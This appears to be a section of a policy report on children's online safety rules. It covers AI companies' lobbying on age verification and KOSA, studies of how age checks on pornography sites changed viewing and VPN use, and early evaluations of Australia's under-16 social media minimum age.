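OpenAI disclosed its role in an official filing. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), which its policy executive Ann O'Leary signed on January 22, names the campaign committee as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, "sponsored by OpenAI". But the coalition's website and its emails to child-safety groups did not mention the company, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarises an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. The Standard described the coalition as entirely funded by OpenAI. Gizmodo also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure.

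Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed* that at least two groups withdrew their support after learning of the connection to OpenAI. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out earlier and declined to join. He said he didn't want OpenAI to "write their own rules for how they interact with children." By then the ballot measure was on hold and its sponsors were negotiating with the legislature, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. It also says the Standard called the priorities the groups had endorsed "vague but fairly uncontroversial." The groups may therefore have agreed with the priorities and still objected to lending their names to OpenAI.

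OpenAI has demanded more openness from its own critics than the coalition showed. The Decoder quotes O'Leary asking for "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and asking whether their backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors. The child-safety groups could reasonably have asked the coalition similar questions, since the answers affected whether they wanted to join.

OpenAI later supported SB 1119, the chatbot bill that became Adam's Law. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) praised the bill's requirements for age checks and audits, and described how ChatGPT for Teens already provided many of the protections. The requirements therefore give OpenAI an advantage over competitors that still have to build such a product. But OpenAI was also supporting a bill co-written by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose previous bill, AB 1064, it had opposed. The critics' campaign may have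 contributed to this change by making the ballot measure harder to pass.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Companies have also supported one law in return for another. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), first introduced in 2022, passed the Senate in 2024 but did not become law. Engadget's *OpenAI endorses the Kids Online Safety Act* reports that the current version would let minors opt out of "addictive" features and algorithmic recommendations. The Senate version also includes a duty of care, which requires reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. According to its text, the bill does not require age verification. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt, Joe Mullin argues that the wider House package would still push companies to check everyone's age, because that would be the safest way to comply with its many different rules.

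OpenAI endorsed KOSA on May 13, 2026. *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes her co-sponsor Richard Blumenthal as saying that the bill's opponents were increasingly just Mark Zuckerberg and his lobbyists. Blumenthal ignored the civil liberties groups that also opposed it. Masnick guessed that OpenAI was offering its support in exchange for the removal of bills aimed at AI.

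Less than four weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating a similar exchange. A spokesperson for Blackburn confirmed that Blackburn was leading talks on a package that would preempt some state AI laws and include KOSA, age-verification requirements and a deepfakes bill. The spokesperson said the package would not override all state laws on AI or child safety. Blackburn had been the main obstacle to the last major attempt to stop states from regulating AI, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, so the White House had good reason to deal with her.

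On June 16 Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA, according to Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026). The group, which opposes the bill, says Meta had lobbied for both AI preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, and changed its position after reports that both would be in the legislative package. Axios also says the reversal was reportedly part of a deal. Meta had helped defeat KOSA in 2024 and was still fighting it in 2025, so the prospect of getting two other laws explains the change better than a new concern for children does.

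The evidence against OpenAI is much weaker. The White House talks make Masnick's guess more plausible, but nobody has shown that OpenAI took part in them or endorsed KOSA in return for anything. OpenAI also supported SB 1119 in August, which counts against the guess because the bill is the kind of AI-specific state law that OpenAI supposedly wanted to avoid.

In Yandle's example, Baptists and bootleggers wanted the same Sunday law, but in this package the children's advocates wanted KOSA and much of the technology industry wanted preemption. An advocate who was offered this trade would have to decide whether KOSA would protect children more than the state laws that Congress might override, which would depend heavily on whether the duty of care survived. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House passed its own package without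 that duty by 267 votes to 117. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

### The charge against Anthropic

In mid-2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a proposal for outside testing of frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, and that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

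In August, David Sacks, who had left his White House post, again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. As Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate startups and open-source models as competitors. Sacks compared the proposed regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues for model approval and an advantage for China.

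Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, but said this was very different from a future with only one or a few companies. He said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

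The exemptions work well for small companies that stay small, but they are less help to a startup that is catching up with Anthropic, because the rules would begin to apply just as it became a serious competitor. How much this matters depends on the cost of testing compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If training costs far more, the rules would keep out few companies that could otherwise afford to compete.

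Sacks's claim that only Anthropic could comply is hard to believe, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI want similar testing. All three companies might still benefit from keeping others out, but they also had a simpler reason to want a law. The US government had already stepped in twice that summer to restrict or delay frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, with no settled procedure. A company could reasonably prefer known rules to such interventions, even if the rules gave it no competitive advantage.

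Kahn defends regulation with the example of San Francisco's restaurants. He admits that large chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but not that they would in an industry where only a few companies can afford to compete even without the rules.

### Comparing the three campaigns

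| Campaign | Who would bear the cost | What the company disclosed | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta on app-store checks | Mainly Apple and Google, with some duties for app developers | Lobbied openly, but did not directly answer questions about funding the Digital Childhood Alliance | Other companies do most of the checking |
| OpenAI on the California ballot measure | AI companies, including OpenAI, and families who could no longer bring class actions | Named itself in a state filing, while the coalition's emails and website left it out | Protection from large lawsuits, and rules close to its existing practice |
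| Anthropic and other frontier developers on testing | The developers themselves, and any rival that reached the frontier | Published proposals under their leaders' names | Predictable rules, and possibly fewer new rivals |

The argument for regulatory capture is strongest for OpenAI's ballot measure because it would ban class actions. Meta's campaign mostly moves costs from Meta to two other very large companies, which is self-serving but does little to protect Meta from small competitors. The frontier developers were the most open about what they wanted, and they would have to follow the rules themselves. Whether those rules would also shut out competitors depends on thresholds and testing costs that Congress has not settled.

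### What a company's support can and can't show

A company has a financial reason to support any rule it expects to gain from, whatever the rule does to everyone else. Suppose two rules would each earn a company $10 million and cost the public $40 million. The first would prevent $100 million worth of harm to children, while the second would prevent only $5 million worth. The company has the same financial reason to support both, so its support doesn't help anyone tell the good rule from the bad one.

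In the dispute over app stores, Meta would gain if the bills passed, and Apple and Google would gain if they failed. Someone who rejects the bills because Meta would profit should, by the same reasoning, support them because Apple and Google would profit from their defeat. Yandle's theory also implies that a business interest is a poor sign of a bad rule, because if lasting regulation usually needs a business that profits from it, many good rules will have one too.

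Knowing who is behind a rule is still useful, because a company will push for the version that suits it best. Legislators can then look for the terms that benefit the company and ask what each one does for children. They could have removed the ban on class actions from OpenAI's measure, for example, and kept the independent audits.

In 2026, Josh Golin of Fairplay refused to join OpenAI's coalition, but when the company endorsed KOSA, which Fairplay also supports, he welcomed the momentum behind the bill. Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026) still urged people to listen to parents and advocates rather than to technology companies.

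## Did age checks reduce the viewing of pornography?

An age-check law protects children only if it changes what they see online. The best evidence comes from pornography sites, because researchers have tracked visits to them before and after many separate laws. American adults spent about 10% less time on the leading sites once the laws took effect. Nobody has measured the effect on American minors. British data suggest that age checks keep some children off the sites that use them, but many sites still don't check ages.

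### How sites responded to the American laws

The laws required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, but Pornhub, the largest, blocked every visitor in most states that passed one. The exceptions were Louisiana, where an outside firm verifies ages, and Ohio, where Pornhub argued that the law didn't apply to it. The next two largest video sites, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Their owner is in the Czech Republic, and it was unclear whether a state could sue a foreign company. Florida has since sued both sites.

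American studies therefore mostly measure what happens when a large site closes to everyone. An age check that adults could pass would probably reduce their viewing less. In both cases, people can keep viewing pornography mainly through circumvention, such as using a VPN to appear to be in another state, or substitution, which here means moving to a site that ignores the law.

### Measuring viewing that continues through a VPN

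The most detailed study is *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by the economists Brown, Davis and Pope (2026). It uses records from Comscore, a media measurement company, covering about 550,000 computers, phones and tablets from January 2022 to December 2024. Comscore's participants install software that logs which sites they visit and for how long.

Because the software runs on the participant's own device, it records a visit whether or not a VPN is on. Comscore also assigns each device to a place using what it knows about the participant, not the internet connection's apparent location, so a Texan who connects through a server in New York still counts as a Texan. The records don't show whether a VPN was running, so the economists inferred it from time spent on Pornhub in states that the site had blocked, where visitors were presumably using VPNs.

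The economists compared 15 states that had a law with states where Pornhub was still available, from 16 weeks before each block to eight weeks after it. Suppose weekly viewing fell by 0.8 minutes per device in a blocked state and by 0.3 minutes elsewhere. The block can't have caused the fall elsewhere, so its estimated effect is the difference, 0.5 minutes. This method assumes that viewing in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the block. Pornhub use had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, which supports the assumption.

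Four to eight weeks after a block, time spent on Pornhub had fallen by 54%. Time spent on XVideos had risen by about a third, and on XNXX by about a fifth. Total time spent on all adult sites, including more than 200,000 small ones, fell by 8%.

### Where 100 hours of viewing went

Brown and colleagues then looked at the 25 most used sites, which accounted for about three-quarters of all the time spent. They grouped these sites by whether each had restricted access in any way and calculated what happened to every 100 hours people had previously spent on them.

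| What happened to the time | Hours | Share of the time on complying sites |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that ignored the law | 50 | Not applicable |
| It continued on complying sites, presumably through VPNs | 30 | 60% |
| It moved from complying to non-complying sites | 10 | 20% |
| It stopped | 10 | 20% |

Half of the viewing was on sites that ignored the law, so it was unaffected. Only a fifth of the other half stopped. Almost all of the viewing time that moved went to XVideos and XNXX, and the economists found no meaningful shift to obscure sites. This partly answers Leicht's worry that users would drift to less responsible services. People moved to sites that ignored the law, but these were large sites that many of them probably knew already.

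The 30 hours may overstate VPN use. On Pornhub, 46% of viewing time continued, and the study's figures imply that nearly 80% continued on the other complying sites. Some of those other sites let adults in after an age check, and the economists counted that legal viewing as circumvention. They considered this negligible because Pornhub had "the vast majority" of the time on complying sites, but its share was about 59% by their own numbers. They also judged compliance partly by visiting the sites in May 2026, so a site that began to comply after 2024 may have been open to everyone during the study. These problems affect how the remaining 90 hours are divided, but not the estimate that 10 hours stopped.

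The sample has limits too. The software doesn't record private browsing windows, which many people use for pornography. Private browsing doesn't get around a state block, so the percentages could still be right, but only if people who browse privately respond like everyone else, and those people may well be more likely to own a VPN. Computers make up 87% of the devices in the sample, while Pornhub says that about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether people eventually return or give up.

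### What full compliance could achieve

These results give a rough upper limit on how much viewing a fully enforced law could stop. If every site complied and the share of viewing that continued through VPNs stayed at 60%, at most 40 of the 100 hours would stop. Using Pornhub's figure of 46% instead would raise the limit to 54 hours.

The calculation assumes that people who now use XVideos would respond to a block as Pornhub's users did. It also assumes that nobody would switch to pornography on social media or in private messages, and that people who had moved to XVideos would stop altogether if it blocked them. Some of them would surely get a VPN, so the real number would be lower than 40. But a VPN gets around the checks only if some other place doesn't require them. If most countries required them, v would fall and more viewing could stop.

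The gap between 10 hours and 40 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the American laws achieved little partly because half the market ignored them. A legislature could address this enforcement problem without asking any more of the adults who already face checks.

### What search and traffic data add

Other researchers have used Google Trends, which reports how often people search for a term. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) compared searches in states that had passed laws to searches in a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states chosen to match the first group's earlier searches. Three months after the laws, searches for the main complying site were down 51%. Searches for a large non-complying site were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%.

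The first two figures are percentages of different amounts, so they don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose the complying site had 100 hours of viewing a week and the other site had 50. These percentage changes would cut the total from 150 hours to about 123. If the starting figures were reversed, the total would rise to about 173.

Google Trends can't show which case is closer to the truth. It scales each term from 0 to 100 against its own peak, so nobody can add up the results for two sites. It doesn't measure how long people stay on a site or count visitors who type in the address. It also locates people by their internet connection, so a Texan using a New York server appears to be searching from New York. But Lang and colleagues found that searches for these sites closely tracked estimated visits between 2020 and 2025, so searches are a reasonable guide to the direction of change at each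 site. The 51% fall is also close to the 54% fall that the Comscore records show for Pornhub.

Agarwal and colleagues (2026), whose work Brown and colleagues summarise, used estimates of site traffic in five states with laws and ten without. They also found that visits shifted to non-complying sites, and that total visits to 24 popular sites fell. Visits are a closer measure of viewing than searches, but a ten-second visit counts as much as an hour-long one. Someone trying one blocked site after another could make more visits while watching less.

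*Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025) found that searches for VPNs rose by about 47% in the week that Pornhub blocked a state and stayed higher for about 20 weeks. People may have kept using VPNs after searches declined, because someone who has installed one has no reason to keep searching for it. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and settled at about 25% above their earlier level, which suggests that some people were still looking for alternatives months later.

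### The missing minors

None of these studies measures viewing by minors, which the laws were meant to reduce. Comscore doesn't collect data on devices that belong to minors, and Google Trends doesn't reveal anyone's age. The 10 hours of viewing that stopped were mostly, and perhaps entirely, viewing by adults, who had a legal right to it. Someone who thinks adults should watch less pornography may count that as a benefit, but it is a side effect of a law justified by child protection.

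Ford estimates that the United States has about 25 adult viewers of pornography for every viewer aged 13 to 17. If a law deterred the same share of each group, it would deter 25 adults for each teenager. By his reckoning, the law would be worthwhile only if the good of deterring one teenager were more than 25 times the harm of deterring one adult. Many parents would accept that trade, and the ratio of adults to teenagers deterred would be much lower if sites checked ages and let adults in instead of blocking everyone. Ford admits that there is no evidence on how the deterrent effect differs by age, but he concludes that the harms seem to exceed the benefits.

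Brown and colleagues offer two indirect clues about teenagers. First, they presume that teenagers' internet habits are not too different from those of people aged 18 to 24. This older group cut its viewing less than people aged 25 to 44 did, apparently because more of them used VPNs. Second, children sometimes share home computers with their parents, and viewing fell more on computers in households with children than in those without. This suggests that minors cut back more than adults, though parents may also behave differently from other adults. The two clues conflict, and the economists call the evidence on minors inconclusive.

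There are good reasons to expect either result. Teenagers may already know how to use a VPN because of school filters, and they can learn workarounds from friends. Many also see pornography on social media, which most of the American laws don't cover. In a 2023 survey that the economists cite, 38% of the teenagers who sought out pornography watched it weekly on social media, compared with 44% on pornography sites.

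But a 14-year-old may not be able to pay for a VPN, or may need a parent's approval for every app on their phone. Minors may also know fewer alternative sites than adults. Younger children often come across pornography without looking for it, and even a weak barrier could stop that. So a check might greatly reduce what a nine-year-old sees but have very little effect on a determined 16-year-old boy, and a single average for "minors" would hide the difference.

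### Compliance in Britain

Britain has better data on children, and its regulator has pursued sites that don't comply. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that by June 2026 all ten of the most popular pornography sites in the UK had age checks. Of the top 100, 64 had them, up from 41 in August 2025, and another ten blocked British visitors. XVideos and XNXX, which ignored the American laws, both check ages in Britain.

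The remaining 26 sites in the top 100 were open to anyone. Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services, and the top 100 account for a little over 20% of visitors to adult sites. About 90% of the busier sites Ofcom examined had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of those with less traffic. The number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen steadily since January 2026, because sites without checks have become popular enough to enter the list.

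Ofcom compared estimated traffic at 58 sites. Daily visitors fell sharply at those that introduced checks in July 2025. At the 17 sites that never introduced them, the average stayed broadly stable, but ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Not all the visitors who left the sites with checks moved to these 17. Some may have stopped viewing pornography, but others may have moved to sites outside the sample or used VPNs, whose traffic the estimates partly miss.

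By July 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations covering 88 adult sites, and 73% of them had then added checks or blocked British users. On September 4, Ofcom (2026) fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced checks. Enforcement seems to change what sites do, although a regulator that investigates a few dozen sites at a time will struggle with 20,000. On September 23, Ofcom (2026) announced an investigation into whether Aylo, which owns Pornhub, the largest site, had met its duty to keep children from seeing pornography.

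### What British children did

Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) comes closest to measuring what the American studies could not. With consent from parents and children, researchers installed tracking software on devices used by 701 children aged 8 to 14. They followed each child for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026, after the checks had begun.

In that month 8% of the children visited at least one pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks. The other half, 4% of all the children, visited at least one site without a check and so probably saw pornography. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% arrived from a search engine at least once, which suggests that they were looking for pornography.

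Most visits were short, with 87% lasting less than 30 seconds. Ofcom thinks many children were moving quickly from site to site in search of one that would let them in. That is plausible, but short visits are weak evidence that a check stopped anyone, because pop-up advertisements and children who quickly lose interest also produce them. At the two unchecked sites for which Ofcom gives figures, 58% and 75% of visits lasted less than 10 seconds, compared with 41% at Pornhub.

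The averages also leave out one child who spent almost 16 hours in the month on sites without checks, more than all the other children combined spent on pornography sites. Ofcom had a sound statistical reason to report this case separately, but it shows that the checks did not stop a child who knew where to find sites without them.

The study can't show whether viewing fell. Ofcom ran an earlier round before most of the checks began, but it has since changed how it recruits children and screens the data, and says the two rounds are not comparable. Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub in the first round. In the second, Pornhub's check worked in his case, but his total time doubled to about an hour across 25 sites, including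 25 minutes on one site without a check.

The study leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are probably more likely to look for pornography, since visits rose with age among the younger children. Using a personal VPN on an iPhone also switches off the tracking software, so the study may miss some of the children who got around the checks. Ofcom plans another round later in 2026. If it keeps the same methods, researchers can follow changes over time, but will still have no comparable figure from before the checks.

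### Who is using the VPNs?

VPN use in Britain jumped when the checks began. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said that daily users of VPN apps doubled to about 1.5 million, then fell to around 1 million by the end of September 2025. ISPreview, which quotes her, notes that Ofcom had not made clear how it reached these figures. If they are right, about 250,000 more people a day were using VPN apps in late September than before the checks.

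Surveys suggest that most of the new VPN users were adults. Internet Matters, a British online safety group, surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in October and November 2025 and found no increase in their VPN use. Childnet's *Young people's use of VPNs* (2025) reports that 21% of children aged 8 to 17 had used one. Cawthorne (2025), writing about the same survey, says that 23% of young users had started in the previous three months, close to the 21% who had started a year earlier, and concludes that the July jump "cannot be attributed to children." Only about 420 children in Childnet's survey had used a VPN, so it could have missed a modest rise.

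Survey estimates of VPN use among children differ. Ofcom found that 25% of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the past six months, and 5% had done so to reach content or features meant for older people. In a YouGov poll of the same age group, only 14% had used one over a full year, and about 1% had done so to reach content for older people. The VPN Trust Initiative (2026), an industry group with an interest in showing that children rarely misuse VPNs, commissioned the YouGov poll. Children may also be reluctant to admit that they use VPNs or to say why.

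A small percentage of all children can be a large share of those who would look for pornography. Suppose 20 in every 100 children would look for it and 5 in every 100 use a VPN to get it. The survey figure would be 5%, but a quarter of the children the check is meant to stop would be getting past it. Many children also don't need a VPN, since they can go to a site without a check.

### Checks elsewhere in Europe

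A law doesn't guarantee that sites will comply. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, examined 154 adult websites that were popular in at least one of four European countries. They visited each site through a connection in each country and recorded whether it had an age check.

| Country visited from | Sites with an age check, out of 154 |
|---|---|
| UK | 69 |
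| France | 38 |
| Germany | 7 |
| Italy | 4 |

Many of the same sites therefore check visitors from Britain and let in visitors from Germany, even though Germany has required checks for more than two decades. These companies clearly have the technology, so the difference probably depends more on how much they fear each country's regulator. In US states with mandates, researchers at Georgia Tech who crawled websites also found low compliance among those that describe themselves as mainly adult. But they found checks on more than 500 websites in New York, which had no such mandate, so some companies apply one state's rules elsewhere.

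Lavermicocca and colleagues also tested the checks and got past many of them with cheap, widely available tools. The number of sites with checks therefore overstates how well the checks would stop a determined teenager. It is a better guide to how many sites would stop a younger child who arrived by accident.

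## Has a minimum age for social media made children better off?

On December 10, 2025, Australia became the first country to require the main social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Children mostly use social media openly and with their friends, so this law, unlike age checks on pornography sites, has to change the habits of whole groups. Most children stayed on the platforms during the first year, and the regulator's study found no change in their wellbeing after three months.

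### What the law requires

The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from creating or keeping accounts. When the law began, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, considered ten platforms covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and games such as Roblox are exempt. Companies that break the law face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and parents cannot consent to an exception.

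The law restricts accounts but not viewing. A 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in, so use could stay fairly high even if every platform complied. The duty applies platform-wide, and companies choose how to check ages, though eSafety told them that asking for a birth date would not be enough. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms have used both ID checks and age estimation.

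Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta put its own total at 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts after a year. These totals don't show how many children left, because one child may have had accounts on several platforms and may have opened new ones afterwards.

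### The regulator's first evaluation

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better picture because it asked children directly. eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each, in November and December 2025. It surveyed 1,021 of these families again in March and April 2026, and reported results for the 803 children who were still under 16. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report. eSafety did the analysis itself, and it also enforces the law.

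| Measure | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use, among those whose child used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |
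| Parents who supported the law | 68.6% | 68.1% |

Account ownership fell by about 10 percentage points, or a fifth, but far fewer children stopped using the platforms. Of every 100 children surveyed, about 52 had an account beforehand. Three months later, 37 of them still had one, 13 did not, and a couple were unaccounted for. Ten of those 13 still used a restricted platform without their own account, so only 3 children in 100 had gone from having an account to not using these platforms. Another 5 in 100 had gained an account.

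The evaluation has no control group. It compares the same children before and after the law, so anything else that changed over those months could affect the results. For example, the children were a few months older by the second survey, and older children use social media more. Account ownership might have risen without the law, in which case the law reduced it by more than 10 points. The first survey also ran into the summer holidays, while the second took place in term time. eSafety suggests this may explain why children reported doing more homework, and it could also explain some of the increase in messaging. The second survey included 218 teenagers aged 16 and 17, who could have served as a rough comparison group, but eSafety left them out of the analysis.

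A smaller study in the British Medical Journal, led by the University of Newcastle in Australia, did report on older teenagers. It followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use stayed about the same among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. If use among those aged 14 and 15 would also have risen without the law, the law's effect was somewhat larger than the slight fall.

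The decline in parents' awareness is the clearest sign of an unwanted effect in eSafety's results. It was concentrated among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. For children aged 10 to 12, the share of parents who didn't know about their child's use rose from 35.4% to 49.1%. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed that the law had solved the problem. Leicht has a similar worry about YouTube Kids, that a reassuring label makes parents less watchful. But publicity before the law began may have made parents unusually attentive during the first survey, in which case awareness would have fallen anyway.

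Other results suggest that the law helped some families. The share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. One parent of a child aged 10 to 12 wrote that government support had given the family's existing rule "extra justification". Parents who already wanted to refuse their children access can benefit in this way even if the platforms never check ages.

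### Wellbeing and the use of AI chatbots

eSafety found no significant change in children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing. The average score on one distress scale did fall, from 11.4 to 10.0, but eSafety still described distress as unchanged. When asked directly, 65.4% of children said the law had had no impact on them, 19.9% described a negative impact and 11.5% a positive one. Before it began, 43.8% had expected a negative impact. Those who did report problems mostly found it harder to keep in touch with friends, while others felt safer online or less pressure to take part.

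Children might also have replaced social media with AI chatbots, which the law doesn't cover. The survey found no significant change in how often they used chatbots, assistants or companions. Before the law, 442 of the 803 children (55%) had used one in the previous four weeks, compared with 462 (58%) afterwards. This is only weak evidence against substitution, because most of the children still had social media and so didn't need to replace it. The survey also counted homework help and simulated friendship together, so a shift from one to the other wouldn't change the total.

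Parents knew less about their children's use of chatbots than about their use of social media. Before the law, 39.3% of parents whose children had used AI in the past four weeks didn't know they had. This adds to the doubts about relying on parental controls.

### Later surveys

In March and April 2026, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, using those too old for the law as a comparison group. They found that 63.8% of those aged 14 and 15 had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. The researchers assumed that without the law the younger group would have used the platforms as much as the older one. On that assumption, the share who complied is 1 − 63.8/87.1, or about 27%.

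The compliance estimate depends on the comparison group. Use rises with age among the older Australians, so 87.1% may be too high a baseline for 14-year-olds, in which case true compliance would be lower. Among American 14- and 15-year-olds, who are closer in age and face no such national law, 97.5% had used one of the platforms. That baseline gives a compliance rate of 35%.

Max Planck Society's *Social media* reports that by a follow-up survey in June, compliance among 14- and 15-year-olds had dropped sharply to 6%, and 92% of them had used a restricted platform in the past week. If the researchers calculated compliance as before, this implies that about 98% of the comparison group were also using the platforms, up from 87% in the first survey. The law had never applied to that group, so something else must have raised the figures, perhaps the season or the way the survey was run. Compliance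 also fell sharply among the 93 teenagers who took part in both surveys, which makes a change in the sample a less likely explanation. The fall in compliance is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers attribute the fall to the value teenagers place on being where their friends are. They asked a separate group of teenagers what share of their peers would have to leave before they would leave too. Those aged 14 and 15 answered 68% on average, but believed that only about 30% had left.

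Thresholds like these can cause compliance to keep falling. Suppose 27 of 100 teenagers are off the platforms, but only 20 are willing to stay off when so few others do. Seven return. With only 20 off, perhaps 17 are willing to stay off, so three more return. This continues until all those still off are willing to stay off at that level. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that compliance would stop falling at around 15%. In the June survey, it had fallen as they predicted, but to below that level. Their thresholds come from hypothetical questions, though, and people often misjudge how they would behave.

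Social status may make this worse. In the same research, 45% of respondents thought teenagers who left the platforms were less popular, and only 4% thought they were more popular. The paper discusses tools that limit screen time as an alternative to bans. Bursztyn runs a company that makes digital wellness tools and Duckworth holds shares in it, so both could gain if governments chose such tools over bans. The company had no role in the research.

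The most recent study, published in JAMA Pediatrics in December 2026, also found little change. Researchers surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July and compared them with a group surveyed in February 2024, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Daily use was similar in both groups. Of the 136 teenagers, 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created at least one, so at least 26 of those who lost an account still had another.

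### Did the policy fail, or did the platforms?

eSafety blames the platforms. Among the 357 children who still had an account, 50.2% said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* calls this the one number worth remembering from the report. On this reading, nobody has properly tried the policy yet, so its results say little about whether it could work.

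That figure somewhat overstates how many accounts went unchecked, because a child with accounts on four platforms counts towards it even if only one of them hadn't asked. For single platforms, the share ranged from 28.2% on Facebook to 48.7% on YouTube. Another 37.1% of the children said their account listed their age as 16 or over, which requires a child to give a false birth date and the platform to accept it. A further 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong, and only 7.4% mentioned a VPN.

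The regulator also found poor practices at companies that did check ages. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, says that some platforms encouraged children who had already declared an age under 16 to try an age check. Some also let children repeat the same check until they passed. Repeated attempts can defeat a fairly accurate system. If it wrongly passes a 15-year-old 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Attempts with the same face aren't fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a child can vary the attempts by changing the lighting or putting on make-up.

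On the other reading, better checks would mostly lead to more circumvention. Three-quarters of the 14- and 15-year-olds in the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues thought the restrictions were easy to get around. The most common workarounds were lying when asked for their age, entering a false birth date at sign-up, and using a parent's or older sibling's account. A quarter of those still using the platforms said an adult or older sibling had helped them sign up again after losing an account. eSafety may have found few determined workarounds because children didn't yet need them.

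To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to follow children whom a platform had checked and removed. If most of them stopped using social media, or used it much less, the main problem would be that platforms check too few children. If they soon returned through a sibling's account or moved to another service, stricter checks would achieve little. The JAMA Pediatrics study shows that many children who lost an account had another, but the other account may have been on a platform that never checked their age. A fair test requires several large platforms to enforce the rule at the same time.

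Work on thresholds suggests that both readings could be partly right. If teenagers stay because their friends stay, removing a quarter of them does little lasting good, while removing three-quarters at once might persuade many of the rest to leave. We would then learn very little from weak enforcement about what strong enforcement could do. But a government that tries strong enforcement to find out has to accept that platforms will wrongly flag more adults as underage.

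### Enforcement so far

Australia has moved slowly towards penalties. In March 2026 eSafety said it had "significant concerns" about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (*Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). It expected to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year (Mediaweek, *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice*, 2026). At the end of July it was still investigating, and in August the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said enforcement action was likely (MLex, 2026).

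The wording of the law partly explains the delay. Even a large number of under-16 accounts doesn't by itself prove a violation. eSafety has to show in court that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which means examining what steps were available, how well they worked, what they cost and which ones the company took. Frontier AI rules that require "reasonable" precautions would raise the same difficulty, because a regulator would have to prove what a careful developer could have done.

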